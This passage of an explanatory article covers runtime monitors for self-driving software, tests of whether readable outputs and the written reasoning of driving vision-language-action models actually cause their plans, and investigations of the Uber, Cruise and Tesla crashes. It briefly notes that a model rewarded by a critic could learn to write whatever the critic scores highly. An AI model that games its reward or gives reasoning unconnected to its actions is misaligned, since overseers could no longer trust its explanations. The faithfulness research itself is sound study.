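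For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% of trips. Guaranteeing that rate with conformal prediction would require at least 999 failure-free calibration trips, all under the same conditions as later driving. Raising the alarm threshold to reach that rate would also mean missing more failures.

### Monitors in a modular stack

A modular stack has the same problem with rare failures, but it gives a monitor more to compare. In the earlier Kalman filter example, the cyclist's predicted position had a standard deviation of 0.58 m and the new measurement had a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Their difference should therefore have a standard deviation of 0.65 m and exceed 1.3 m only about 5% of the time. If larger differences are much more common than that, the sensor, the motion model or the match between objects is probably wrong.

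Monitors can also compare camera detections with lidar, the car's position with the map, and earlier forecasts with what road users then did. An alarm shows which parts disagree, but not which one is right. Spray from a lorry can therefore cause a false alarm if one sensor detects it as an obstacle.

These checks cannot find an error that both sides share. In the earlier example of two sensors that both do badly in heavy rain, comparing them would reveal about 97.5% of one sensor's misses, instead of 99.9% if the misses were independent. Two detectors trained on the same data may both classify the cyclist in the cape as a bag, so comparing them would show no disagreement.

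Agreement about the objects also doesn't guarantee a safe plan. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated collisions with vehicles that behaved dangerously. The network had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 95.8% of SparseDrive's. A monitor that only checked for missed objects would have failed to flag nearly all of them. Comparing the planned trajectory with the detected vehicle's likely path might have caught many, if the forecasts were good enough.

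There is little direct evidence on such monitors. Liang and colleagues adapted two that estimate the risk to the plan from detected road users and their predicted paths. The monitors' areas under the curve were between 50% and 68%, compared with 83–87% for the probes. But on VAD, one monitor caught slightly more failures than the probe, 74% against 71%, at thresholds chosen on the test routes to keep false alarms below 5% of frames. Both monitors took their inputs from the jointly trained networks they monitored, so they had no independent sensors or modules to compare.

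Developers can add some of these checks to an end-to-end policy, such as a separate detector that checks the planned path for obstacles, or a second driving stack as a fallback. The added system has to interpret the scene on its own, and its warnings are independent only to the extent that its sensors, training data and assumptions differ from the policy's.

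## Do a system's readable outputs show why it acted?

An alarm warns people that a car may be about to fail, but it doesn't explain the car's behaviour. Suppose a car brakes for a pale object while its screen shows a box labelled "cyclist". Most people would conclude that the car braked because it had detected a cyclist. They could be wrong, because a readable output doesn't always affect the car's plan.

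An output is readable if people can understand it, and the plan depends on it if changing it would have changed the plan. In a strict modular stack, people can read the same data that the plan depends on. The planner gets information about the scene only from messages passed through its interface, so a complete log of those messages, together with the planner's settings and stored state, contains everything it used. If the logged label is "plastic bag", an engineer can change it to "cyclist", run the planner again and see whether the new plan makes the car brake.

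Jointly trained networks also output bounding boxes and lanes, but their planners may use hidden features, such as UniAD's learned queries, that these outputs do not reflect.

### Switching off the readable parts

PARA-Drive, a 2024 network by Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, is an extreme case. The team trained its four parts side by side: one for mapping, one for tracking and path forecasts, one for occupancy forecasts, and one for planning. All four use the same top-down features of the scene, and none receives another's output.

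After training, developers can switch off everything except the shared features and the planner, and the car still gets a plan. Weng and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the reduced network runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Developers can turn on the other parts for a display or a safety check, or run them less often than the planner.

No box or lane line on PARA-Drive's display caused its plan, so the presence or absence of a box does not prove to an auditor whether the planner took a cyclist into account. The log may also lack boxes for the moment in question, although someone with the recorded images could later run the parts of the system that produce them.

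The boxes are still useful evidence because they come from the same features as the plan. A missing box therefore suggests that those features represent the cyclist poorly. The readable parts also shape the features during training, as Weng and colleagues found in open-loop tests on nuScenes when they left out one part at a time.

| Trained alongside the planner | Collision rate | Average error of the plan | Plans leaving the road |
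|---|---|---|---|
| All three readable parts | 0.20% | 0.57 m | 0.32% |
| No mapping | 0.16% | 0.53 m | 0.71% |
| No occupancy forecasts | 0.64% | 0.82 m | 4.19% |
| No tracking and path forecasts | 0.60% | 0.86 m | 4.05% |

So the planner benefits from training alongside these tasks, even though it never uses their answers.

In another experiment, Weng and colleagues cut the planner off from the shared features and instead gave it either a single readable output or the hidden features behind that output.

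| Planner's only view of the scene | Readable output: collisions, error | Hidden features: collisions, error |
|---|---|---|
| Road users | 0.97%, 1.10 m | 0.14%, 0.54 m |
| Map | 1.22%, 1.59 m | 0.20%, 0.58 m |
| Occupancy | 1.85%, 3.26 m | 0.38%, 0.78 m |

Hidden features worked much better in every row. The map row is the most surprising. A map contains no other cars, yet the planner that received only hidden map features rarely hit any. Those features probably also carry information about traffic or the car's own motion, so a part's name is a poor guide to what it passes on. However, the table overstates how much a readable interface worsens driving, because no version received boxes and a map together. Look's conventional planners did receive UniAD's readable outputs together, and the best one drove better than UniAD's own planner.

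### Testing what a plan depends on

To test for dependence, researchers change one thing and run the planner again. Let z be the output they want to test and h everything else the planner receives. If f is the planner and z′ is the changed output, then

effect of the change = ‖f(z′, h) − f(z, h)‖

Researchers can test whether a readable output, such as the box drawn around a detected object, affects the plan by editing the output, running the planner again, and measuring the distance between the two plans. In PARA-Drive, this distance is always zero for a displayed box, because the planner does not take the box as an input. Some other networks pass queries, which are internal feature vectors, to the planner, so researchers have to edit the queries instead of the boxes.

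Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did this with SparseDrive, the jointly trained network that UniUncer later extended. They set the features of one detected road user to zero, ran the planning part again and measured how far the plan moved. They then compared this influence with a score for whether the road user could physically matter:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence, π is how far the object overlaps the car's path, τ is higher when a collision is closer in time, and ω is a weight for the object's class. High influence but a low ρ suggests that the planner relies on something that should not affect it.

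The researchers first tried this on an artificial planner with known faults, one of which made it brake near mailboxes. The mailboxes had slightly more influence on its plans than vehicles in or entering its path, so influence alone could not expose the fault. A method that flagged every influential object found 92% of the faulty dependences, but only 34% of its flags were right. A method that combined influence with ρ found 89%, and 95% of its flags were right.

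On average across 81 real frames, road users that could affect SparseDrive's path had 9.5 times as much influence on its plan as those that could not. But in some frames, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan as much as a relevant one did. Making the planner ignore these irrelevant road users changed its open-loop error by less than 0.1 m, so an ordinary driving score would not have revealed the problem.

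The method handles uncertain objects poorly because ρ includes the detector's confidence. Suppose the pale object is directly in the car's path, with a confidence of 0.3 and a class weight of 1, so its ρ is 0.3. If it has more influence on the plan than anything else, its suspicion score is 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7. This is above the threshold of 0.5 used for SparseDrive, so the audit would flag sensible caution as a fault.

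Removal tests can also miss real causes. If two cones block a lane, removing either one leaves the lane blocked and the plan unchanged, so both cones appear irrelevant. Setting some of a network's features to zero may also put it in a state that never occurred in training, so its output may reveal little about normal driving.

Adding noise is a gentler alternative. In *CausalVAD* (2026), strong noise in the features that link the car to other road users raised VAD's collision rate from 0.44% to 1.87%. Similar noise in its map features raised the average error from 0.74 m to 2.35 m. VAD's plans therefore depend on both kinds of feature, but the results don't show which object mattered in a given scene. *What Do They See?* (2026) instead edits objects in the camera images, a method that works even if nobody knows where the network represents them.

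### Forcing decisions through named concepts

Developers can also build the dependence into the system. MIT and the self-driving car company Motional did this with CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network). *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, first described it, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

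CW-Net translates the internal features of a trained planner into named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The final decision can use only these concepts, and a display shows the active ones to the person in the car. Motional's Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that this changed driving performance by less than 1% in a comparison with leading planners.

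The team put CW-Net on a real car with a safety driver and an experimental planner that had known gaps. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the car still stopped after the team removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle.

In another test, the car detected a cyclist and stopped, but CW-Net showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. The safety driver became more careful, and the team later found that a separate safety backup had applied the brakes. Anyone reading only the perception output would have concluded that the planner had responded correctly.

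These explanations also helped people predict what the car would do. MIT's Zewe (2026) reports in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that safety drivers on a private track made more accurate predictions, and that a larger simulation study with non-experts had similar results.

Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the decision depends on the concepts. This is an advantage over a display like PARA-Drive's, but it covers only the last step, from concepts to decision. In the cone test, CW-Net showed which concept stopped the car, but not what in the scene had activated that concept. A concept's score may also encode information that its name doesn't suggest. If the network learned to output 0.71 for "close to cyclist" on wet roads and 0.74 on dry ones, the decision could depend on whether the road was wet while the display showed only a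 cyclist. Engineers can look for such leakage by setting a concept's score by hand and checking whether the car responds as the name implies.

### Driving models that write out their reasoning

Some vision-language-action models write a sentence or a longer chain of reasoning before they output a trajectory. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, points out that some designs produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, without making the trajectory depend on the text. In these designs the text, like PARA-Drive's boxes, doesn't necessarily show why the system chose the trajectory.

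*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests four models in which the reasoning does feed into the trajectory. The researchers kept the images the same, edited the model's own text and had it plan again. Some edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Others changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because any rewording can shift a trajectory slightly, the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase.

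The table gives each effect as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras, calculated from the reported average distances. The last column gives the share of unedited outputs in which the trajectory ended on the side the text stated. AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models ran on one dataset of real driving, and ORION ran on another.

| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Stated side matches trajectory |
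|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | – |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 46% |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its trajectory, yet changing the stated decision changed the trajectory less than deleting the text did. The images and the route instruction probably lead the model both to write "left" and to steer left, without the word affecting the steering. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories responded to the content of the text more than any other model's did, but the side it stated predicted where the car would go no better than chance. Agreement between text and trajectory is therefore poor evidence that the text caused the trajectory. A runtime monitor that compares the two, like the one in *Drive the Thoughts*, checks only whether they agree.

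The measure may partly explain the Alpamayo models' low match rates. As *Drive the Thoughts* notes, written reasoning often refers to things in the scene, while a trajectory is a list of coordinates. For example, a car that nudges right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left of where it started. AutoVLA's stated directions seem to have mostly described real turns, since its "left" and "right" trajectories ended about 7 m apart on the other dataset.

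Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between reasoning and driving is weak, but they compare it with the effect of blanking every camera, which is a drastic change. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision moved the end of its trajectory by an average of 2.1 m more than paraphrasing it did, which is over half the width of a typical lane. A weak response can also be good driving, because the car should ignore text edited to say that the road is clear when a pedestrian is in view. But a model that can act against its text in this way must be using other information, so the text doesn't fully explain the decision.

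Manalu and colleagues also digitally removed the object that a model had named as its reason, then ran the model again. In every case, the new text no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the models base their descriptions on the images. The trajectories did not always change to match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was removed, its text described a nudge left because of another vehicle, but its trajectory hardly changed. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

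Other studies point in a similar direction. According to Manalu and colleagues, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without various inputs. Planning stayed strong without written reasoning, and even without images, but got worse without the text describing the car's situation. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car, and what would change if, say, a green light were red. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Across models, scores on these questions were uncorrelated with how well the trajectories adapted to the changed scene. With only 13 models, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

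Developers may be able to train models to explain their actions more faithfully. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds a reward for faithful reasoning, scored by a separate critic network, to the usual reward for an accurate trajectory. The paper trains its model on American data and tests it on about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, with Google's Gemini model helping to judge faithfulness. With this kind of reward, the model could learn to write whatever the critic scores highly. Editing the reasoning text and having the model plan again, as Manalu and colleagues did, would be a good way to check whether the trained model uses its reasoning.

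### Which perception error mattered?

A modular stack's log records what the planner used, but it can also contain many errors. At one moment, perception may place a parked car 30 cm too far left, misjudge a van's size and label a cyclist as a bag. Once engineers know what was really there, they can trace each error to a module, but ordinary perception scores don't show which error changed the plan.

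Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, proposed judging each error by its effect on the planner's preferences. (The title alludes to Kant's view that we know objects only through our own faculties.) They consider a planner that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Let a* be the best action given the true scene, a an alternative, and q the distribution of possible scenes that perception supplies. The planner's preference for a* is

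ξ(q) = E_q[U(s, a*)] − E_q[U(s, a)]

where U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in scene s. If p is the true distribution, the error changes the preference by ξ(q) − ξ(p). Li and Yang split any perception error into a planning-critical part, which causes all of this change, and a planning-invariant part, which causes none.

In their example, a car 2 m wide approaches a cone. Driving into the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard −5, and driving past it 0. The cone is 2 to 3 m to the left of the car's centre line, so driving on is better than braking by 5. Perception places it 0 to 1 m to the left, where the car would hit it, so braking appears better by 5 and an error of 2 m reverses the decision. If perception had placed the cone 2 to 3 m to the right, the error would have been 5 m, but driving on would still have appeared better because the car would miss the cone.

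Li and Yang's score is the largest fall in preference for a* over any alternative the planner considered. It can reveal a dangerous error even when the car does the right thing. In the earlier example, braking has a penalty of 5 and hitting a cyclist has a penalty of 100. If the true chance of a cyclist is 40%, braking is better by 35. If the classifier outputs 10%, the car still brakes, but braking is better by only 5.

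One test of the planner-based score used a planner that had driven on city streets. Over 15 rounds of training, a standard detection score trended upward throughout, but the planner-based score hardly improved after the seventh round, so the later training apparently fixed errors that did not matter for driving. Ten human drivers also compared pairs of scenes in which two measures ranked the errors differently. The drivers agreed with the planner-based score 82% of the time when the other measure was the standard score, and 61% of the time when it was a measure based on changes in the planned trajectory.

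The results apply only to the planner that produced them. In one test, a car that needed about 30 m to stop failed to detect a stationary obstacle. The miss was scored as most serious when the obstacle was 30 m away and less serious at 20 or 25 m, because the car would have hit the closer obstacles even if it had detected them. But braking would have made those collisions slower, so the ranking makes sense only if a slow collision is nearly as bad as a fast one under the planner's utility function, which an investigator might not accept.

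An engineer can apply the same idea to a single log by correcting one error at a time and running the planner again. This works less well when errors overlap, as with the two cones. If perception mislabels the cyclist and estimates the wrong speed, and either error alone would have kept the car from braking, the car still doesn't brake when only one is corrected. The engineer then has to test combinations of corrections, and each additional error doubles their number.

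Even a clear result only identifies which output mattered. If the label "plastic bag" made the car drive on, the engineer still has to find out why the classifier produced that label. Most modern classifiers are trained networks, so this requires the same kinds of tests used on end-to-end policies, such as editing the image or removing features. The task is easier in one respect, because the engineer can compare the classifier's label with what was on the road, while a hidden feature inside an end-to-end policy has no correct value to compare it with.

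## What investigators could reconstruct after crashes

An engineer with a complete log can correct one error at a time and rerun the planner, but investigators of a crash on a public road have only what the car recorded and what its maker gives them. How much they could reconstruct varied widely between the crashes of an Uber test car in Tempe in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023, and a group of Teslas in poor visibility.

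### Tempe: a track that kept starting again

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's modular software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed what the software had calculated in the last few seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Its last column shows whether the software could use the detected object's earlier positions to forecast its path.

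| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement | Earlier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | – |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None yet |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Dropped |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Used |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Dropped at each change |
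| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Dropped |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Used |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Dropped |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Dropped |

The system reported no sensor faults, and radar detected the woman when the car was about 110 m away, but later steps lost that information.

Uber's prediction program used one class at a time. A class that changes several times in about a second is clearly uncertain, but the software treated each label as correct until the next one replaced it. Whenever the label changed, the program also ignored the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of which way the woman was moving. It then used assumptions based on the class, predicting that an "other" object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. The program assigned no goal to pedestrians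 away from a crosswalk. It could project their measured speed forward if the label stayed "pedestrian", but it never gave her that label.

Dropping the earlier positions was probably the most harmful error, because her movement across the road didn't depend on how the system classified her. If the lanes were 3.5 m wide, she walked about 9 m in the 5.6 seconds before impact, or 1.6 m/s. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the lidar had tracked her for about 4 m. Projecting that movement forward would have put her in the car's lane under any classification. A Kalman filter doesn't have to restart when a label changes, and HAICU takes in changing class probabilities along with an object's movement.

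A correct forecast at that moment would still have been early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 50 m from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 72 km/h stops in about 42 m, not counting delays in the software and brakes.

The planner also discarded information, ignoring stationary "other" objects unless they were directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around an unknown object that was partly in its lane. At 1.2 seconds, the forecast put a bicycle fully in the lane, leaving no room to steer around it, and the software only then recognised an emergency.

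The software then held back its response for one second. Uber had added this pause, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause was a crude substitute for estimating how likely an alarm was to be real, much like the half second that Autoware's planner waits before ordering a stop. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

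The car hit her at 63 km/h. Braking at the design limits from the start of the emergency would have reduced this to roughly 50–55 km/h. If the braking had also built up as fast as Uber later allowed, the speed would have been below 40 km/h.

The timeline shows which steps lost the information, but it doesn't explain why the classifier kept changing its answer.

### What the NTSB gave as the cause

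Uber later removed action suppression and changed the prediction program to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. The NTSB asked Uber to assess these changes, and Uber ran its September 2018 software on the recorded sensor data. Uber reported that this version would have classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at a distance of 88 m, and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

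This result doesn't isolate the effect of the tracking error, because the new software contained other changes. Keeping earlier positions would not by itself change the classification from "bicycle" to "pedestrian", so that improvement probably came from another change, such as Uber's new way of combining data from different sensors. Running the old software with only the tracking rule changed would have been more informative.

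The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gave the probable cause as the failure of the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

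The NTSB listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors. The company had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. In its findings, it criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and for not managing the known limits of its software.

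Investigators could explain the car's behavior from its log, but most of the evidence for the probable cause came from the video of the operator and from Uber's procedures. They could have collected that evidence just as easily if the car had used an end-to-end policy.

### Cruise: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the taxi moved right and braked hard but still struck her. After stopping, it tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her forward about 20 feet (6 m).

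Cruise traced this to the software that detects collisions and chooses the car's response. Depending on factors such as where the impact was, who else was involved and how severe it seemed, the car would pull over in many cases and stay still in others. In this crash, the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over.

As with the bag and the cyclist, one wrong label led to the worse action, even though one mistake would do far more harm than the other. If moving with a person under the car is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.1%. Cruise did not say in the filing whether its software calculated that probability.

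Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, analysed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using reports by outside firms that Cruise had hired. A side camera recorded the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not track her after the impact. One of Koopman's lessons is that after a collision, a car needs an accurate picture of the scene before it moves again.

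After finding the cause, Cruise searched its past driving data and ran simulations to estimate how often the error could recur. This took about three weeks. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. On 2 November it recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that the taxi would have stayed still with the updated version. The investigation was probably easier because a separate subsystem had made the decision and people could check its label, "side impact". But Cruise also had full access to its recordings and software, which no outside investigator had at the start.

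Disclosure went much worse. According to the recall filing, Cruise met state and federal regulators on 3 October and reported the crash that day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, but the filing doesn't include what Cruise told them. The law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, but connection problems interfered in some meetings, and nobody pointed out that the taxi had dragged the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had given NHTSA a false report that omitted the dragging.

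Koopman argues that Cruise's reluctance to admit what had happened did the company far more harm later. That reluctance also meant that a readable log was of little use to regulators while only Cruise had access to it.

### Tesla: crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view of the road and to warn the driver early enough to take over.

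NHTSA began a preliminary investigation in October 2024, after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to a more detailed engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The analysis could provide the basis for a recall, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2026).

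By then the investigation included nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on a fatal crash in November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that the monitor is inadequate both before and after the update.

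There may also be more such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labels prevented it from identifying them consistently, and NHTSA adds in a companion document of the same title that this could have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes therefore can't be used to estimate how often the monitor fails.

The defect alleged in the investigation has also changed. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it was that FSD failed to detect or respond appropriately to poor visibility. Now it is that the monitor fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The new allegation is easier to investigate, because people can usually agree on whether a recording shows glare, and logs should show when an alert appeared. It is much harder to establish what a driving policy should have done in the glare, or why it did something else.

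### What NHTSA wants to know

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The answers to several would let the agency evaluate the monitor as a classifier. NHTSA asked for the monitor's cut-off points, the sizes of its training and test sets, and counts of its correct detections, misses, false alarms and the times it correctly did not trigger. It also asked for ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor.

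For each crash, NHTSA wants the FSD version, the number and type of visibility alerts, and the time between the last alert and the crash. It also wants the video, a recreation of what the car's screen would have shown, and a drawing of the planned path with the relevant road users. Together, these records are the nearest equivalent to the Tempe timeline. But as with PARA-Drive's boxes, the objects shown on the screen may not have affected the planned path.

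The agency also wants to know how long the monitor takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and what confidence value triggers each alert. These figures would help distinguish kinds of failure. If the monitor's confidence that the view was degraded stayed low in thick fog, the detector was at fault. If its confidence rose early but stayed below the cut-off, the threshold was too high. If the alert appeared in time and the driver missed it, the warning's design may be the problem.

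In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why and requested any safety tests. It also asked about changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including whether they had made the system miss more hazards. NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using only cameras.

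Tesla was due to answer NHTSA's information requests by 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). One of the eight covers the details of each crash, including the software versions. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

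### Which crashes involved an end-to-end policy?

Tesla moved FSD to an end-to-end policy in stages. In early 2024 it began giving customers version 12, in which one trained network drives on city streets, but it kept older software for motorways until late that year. The dates and places of the first four crashes, as listed by Notebookcheck, therefore give some idea of which software was involved.

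| Crash | Likely software |
|---|---|
| November 2023, Rimrock, Arizona (fatal) | Almost certainly older |
| January 2024, Nipton, California | Probably older |
| March 2024, Red Mills, Virginia | Could be either |
| May 2024, Collinsville, Ohio | Could be either |
| The other five crashes | Not public |

The public evidence so far does not confirm that an end-to-end policy was driving in any of the nine crashes, so they should not count as evidence about how easy such policies are to investigate. The fatal crash happened on a motorway (Interstate 17, according to KQED) and before customers had version 12. For the other crashes, the software version number would show whether an end-to-end policy was driving. NHTSA asked for it in 2024 and 2026, but no public document gives it. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents, which are more likely to involve end-to-end software.

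### What Tesla keeps out of public view

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact, including those that injured or killed someone. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that in virtually all of its reports, Tesla blacks out the crash description, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their crash descriptions.

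Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert accepts that this may partly reflect how many miles its customers drive with the systems on. Without the software versions, outsiders can't compare the crash records of Tesla's older software and its end-to-end policy.

Journalists have recovered some details by matching the remaining fields, such as the city, vehicle, speed and time, to local news. They have to convert the times from UTC, and the time difference may explain why NHTSA dates the Rimrock crash to 28 November while Arizona's public safety department puts it just after 5 p.m. on the 27th. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported three new matches.

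This method has limits. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that had stopped in motorway lanes when other vehicles hit them in October 2025. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was on and that the cars were stationary, but they don't specify whether the system was FSD or Tesla's simpler Autopilot, or explain why the cars had stopped.

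NHTSA can see more than the public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its answers confidential "in perpetuity". Tesla argued that disclosure would help competitors and reveal how it investigates incidents, and that hostile parties could use the information to damage its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla sought confidentiality for an entire follow-up answer, so no public version exists. Some of this information may be commercially sensitive, but a software version number reveals little about how the software works.

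### How much was due to the architecture?

Investigators explained the Tempe and Cruise crashes in more detail than anyone has publicly explained the Tesla crashes. The Tempe and Cruise cars ran modular software, but the cases differ in several other ways that could also explain the gap.

| | Tempe | Cruise | Tesla FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Lidar, radar and cameras | Lidar, radar and cameras | Cameras only |
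| Owner of the cars | Uber | Cruise or GM | Mostly customers |
| Main analysis of the data | NTSB, with Uber's help | Cruise, then firms it hired | Tesla, with NHTSA reviewing |
| Public record | Timeline to a tenth of a second | Recall filing and outside reports | Summaries and redacted reports |

A modular stack is no easier for outsiders to examine than an end-to-end policy if they cannot read its logs. After the Tempe crash, Uber supplied a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor recordings, and one of its managers belonged to the NTSB's automation group. Without that help, investigators might never have learnt that the software discarded an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object.

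A car's sensors affect what investigators can reconstruct. In Tempe, lidar, radar and cameras all recorded where the pedestrian was. In a car that has only cameras, glare that washes out the image also washes out the recording, and investigators may have to rely on witnesses or physical evidence to find out what was ahead. A modular stack with the same cameras would have the same problem.

The agencies also had different tasks and powers. The NTSB set out to explain one accident and make safety recommendations, and it published a detailed account. NHTSA is looking for a defect across more than three million vehicles. It can fine Tesla up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, and could eventually seek a recall. But it must also handle requests to keep business information confidential. This process could lead to a long investigation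 with little public detail, whatever software the cars used.

Architecture probably still made some difference. Suppose an end-to-end policy had been driving in Tempe, with the same sensors and the same cooperation from Uber. Investigators could have recovered the car's speed, the sensor recordings, the planned trajectories and the operator's behaviour, and probably reached the same probable cause. They would not have found a rule that dropped earlier positions, because an end-to-end policy doesn't need one, and tests of why the network drove on would have given less certain results. Uber could correct its tracking rule directly, while the developers of an end-to-end policy would probably have had to retrain it and then check that the rest of its driving hadn't worsened.

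Tesla's monitor suggests that this advantage comes from outputs that people can check, which don't require a fully modular stack. Even if a single network plans the route through fog, NHTSA can ask when the monitor detected the fog and when it warned the driver. The answers would help explain why the driver received no useful warning, but not why the network kept driving towards a vehicle it had failed to detect.

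## What can be checked before a system is approved

Before approving a system, a regulator has to judge how likely it is to crash. Developers can argue that it is safe by showing that each module meets a requirement strict enough to keep the whole car safe, or by counting how often the whole car fails. The first method requires modules with measurable outputs, so it suits modular stacks. The second works for any design, including an end-to-end policy, but it requires a lot of driving.

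### From a limit on the system to a requirement on one module

Engineers often choose a module's uncertainty estimate, and how the planner uses it, by rule of thumb. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, instead derive a requirement from a limit on the whole system:

P(C > c) < α

C is the cost of the system's final decision, c is the highest acceptable cost, and α is the share of decisions whose cost is allowed to exceed c.

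They use assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states what a module may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its output in return. If engineers have the contract for the whole system and the contract for the later modules, they can work out what the earlier module must guarantee. Let l describe a combination of the earlier module's stated uncertainty and its actual error, and let z be the type of scene. The requirement is then

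Σ P(C > c | l, z) × P(l | z) × P(z) < α

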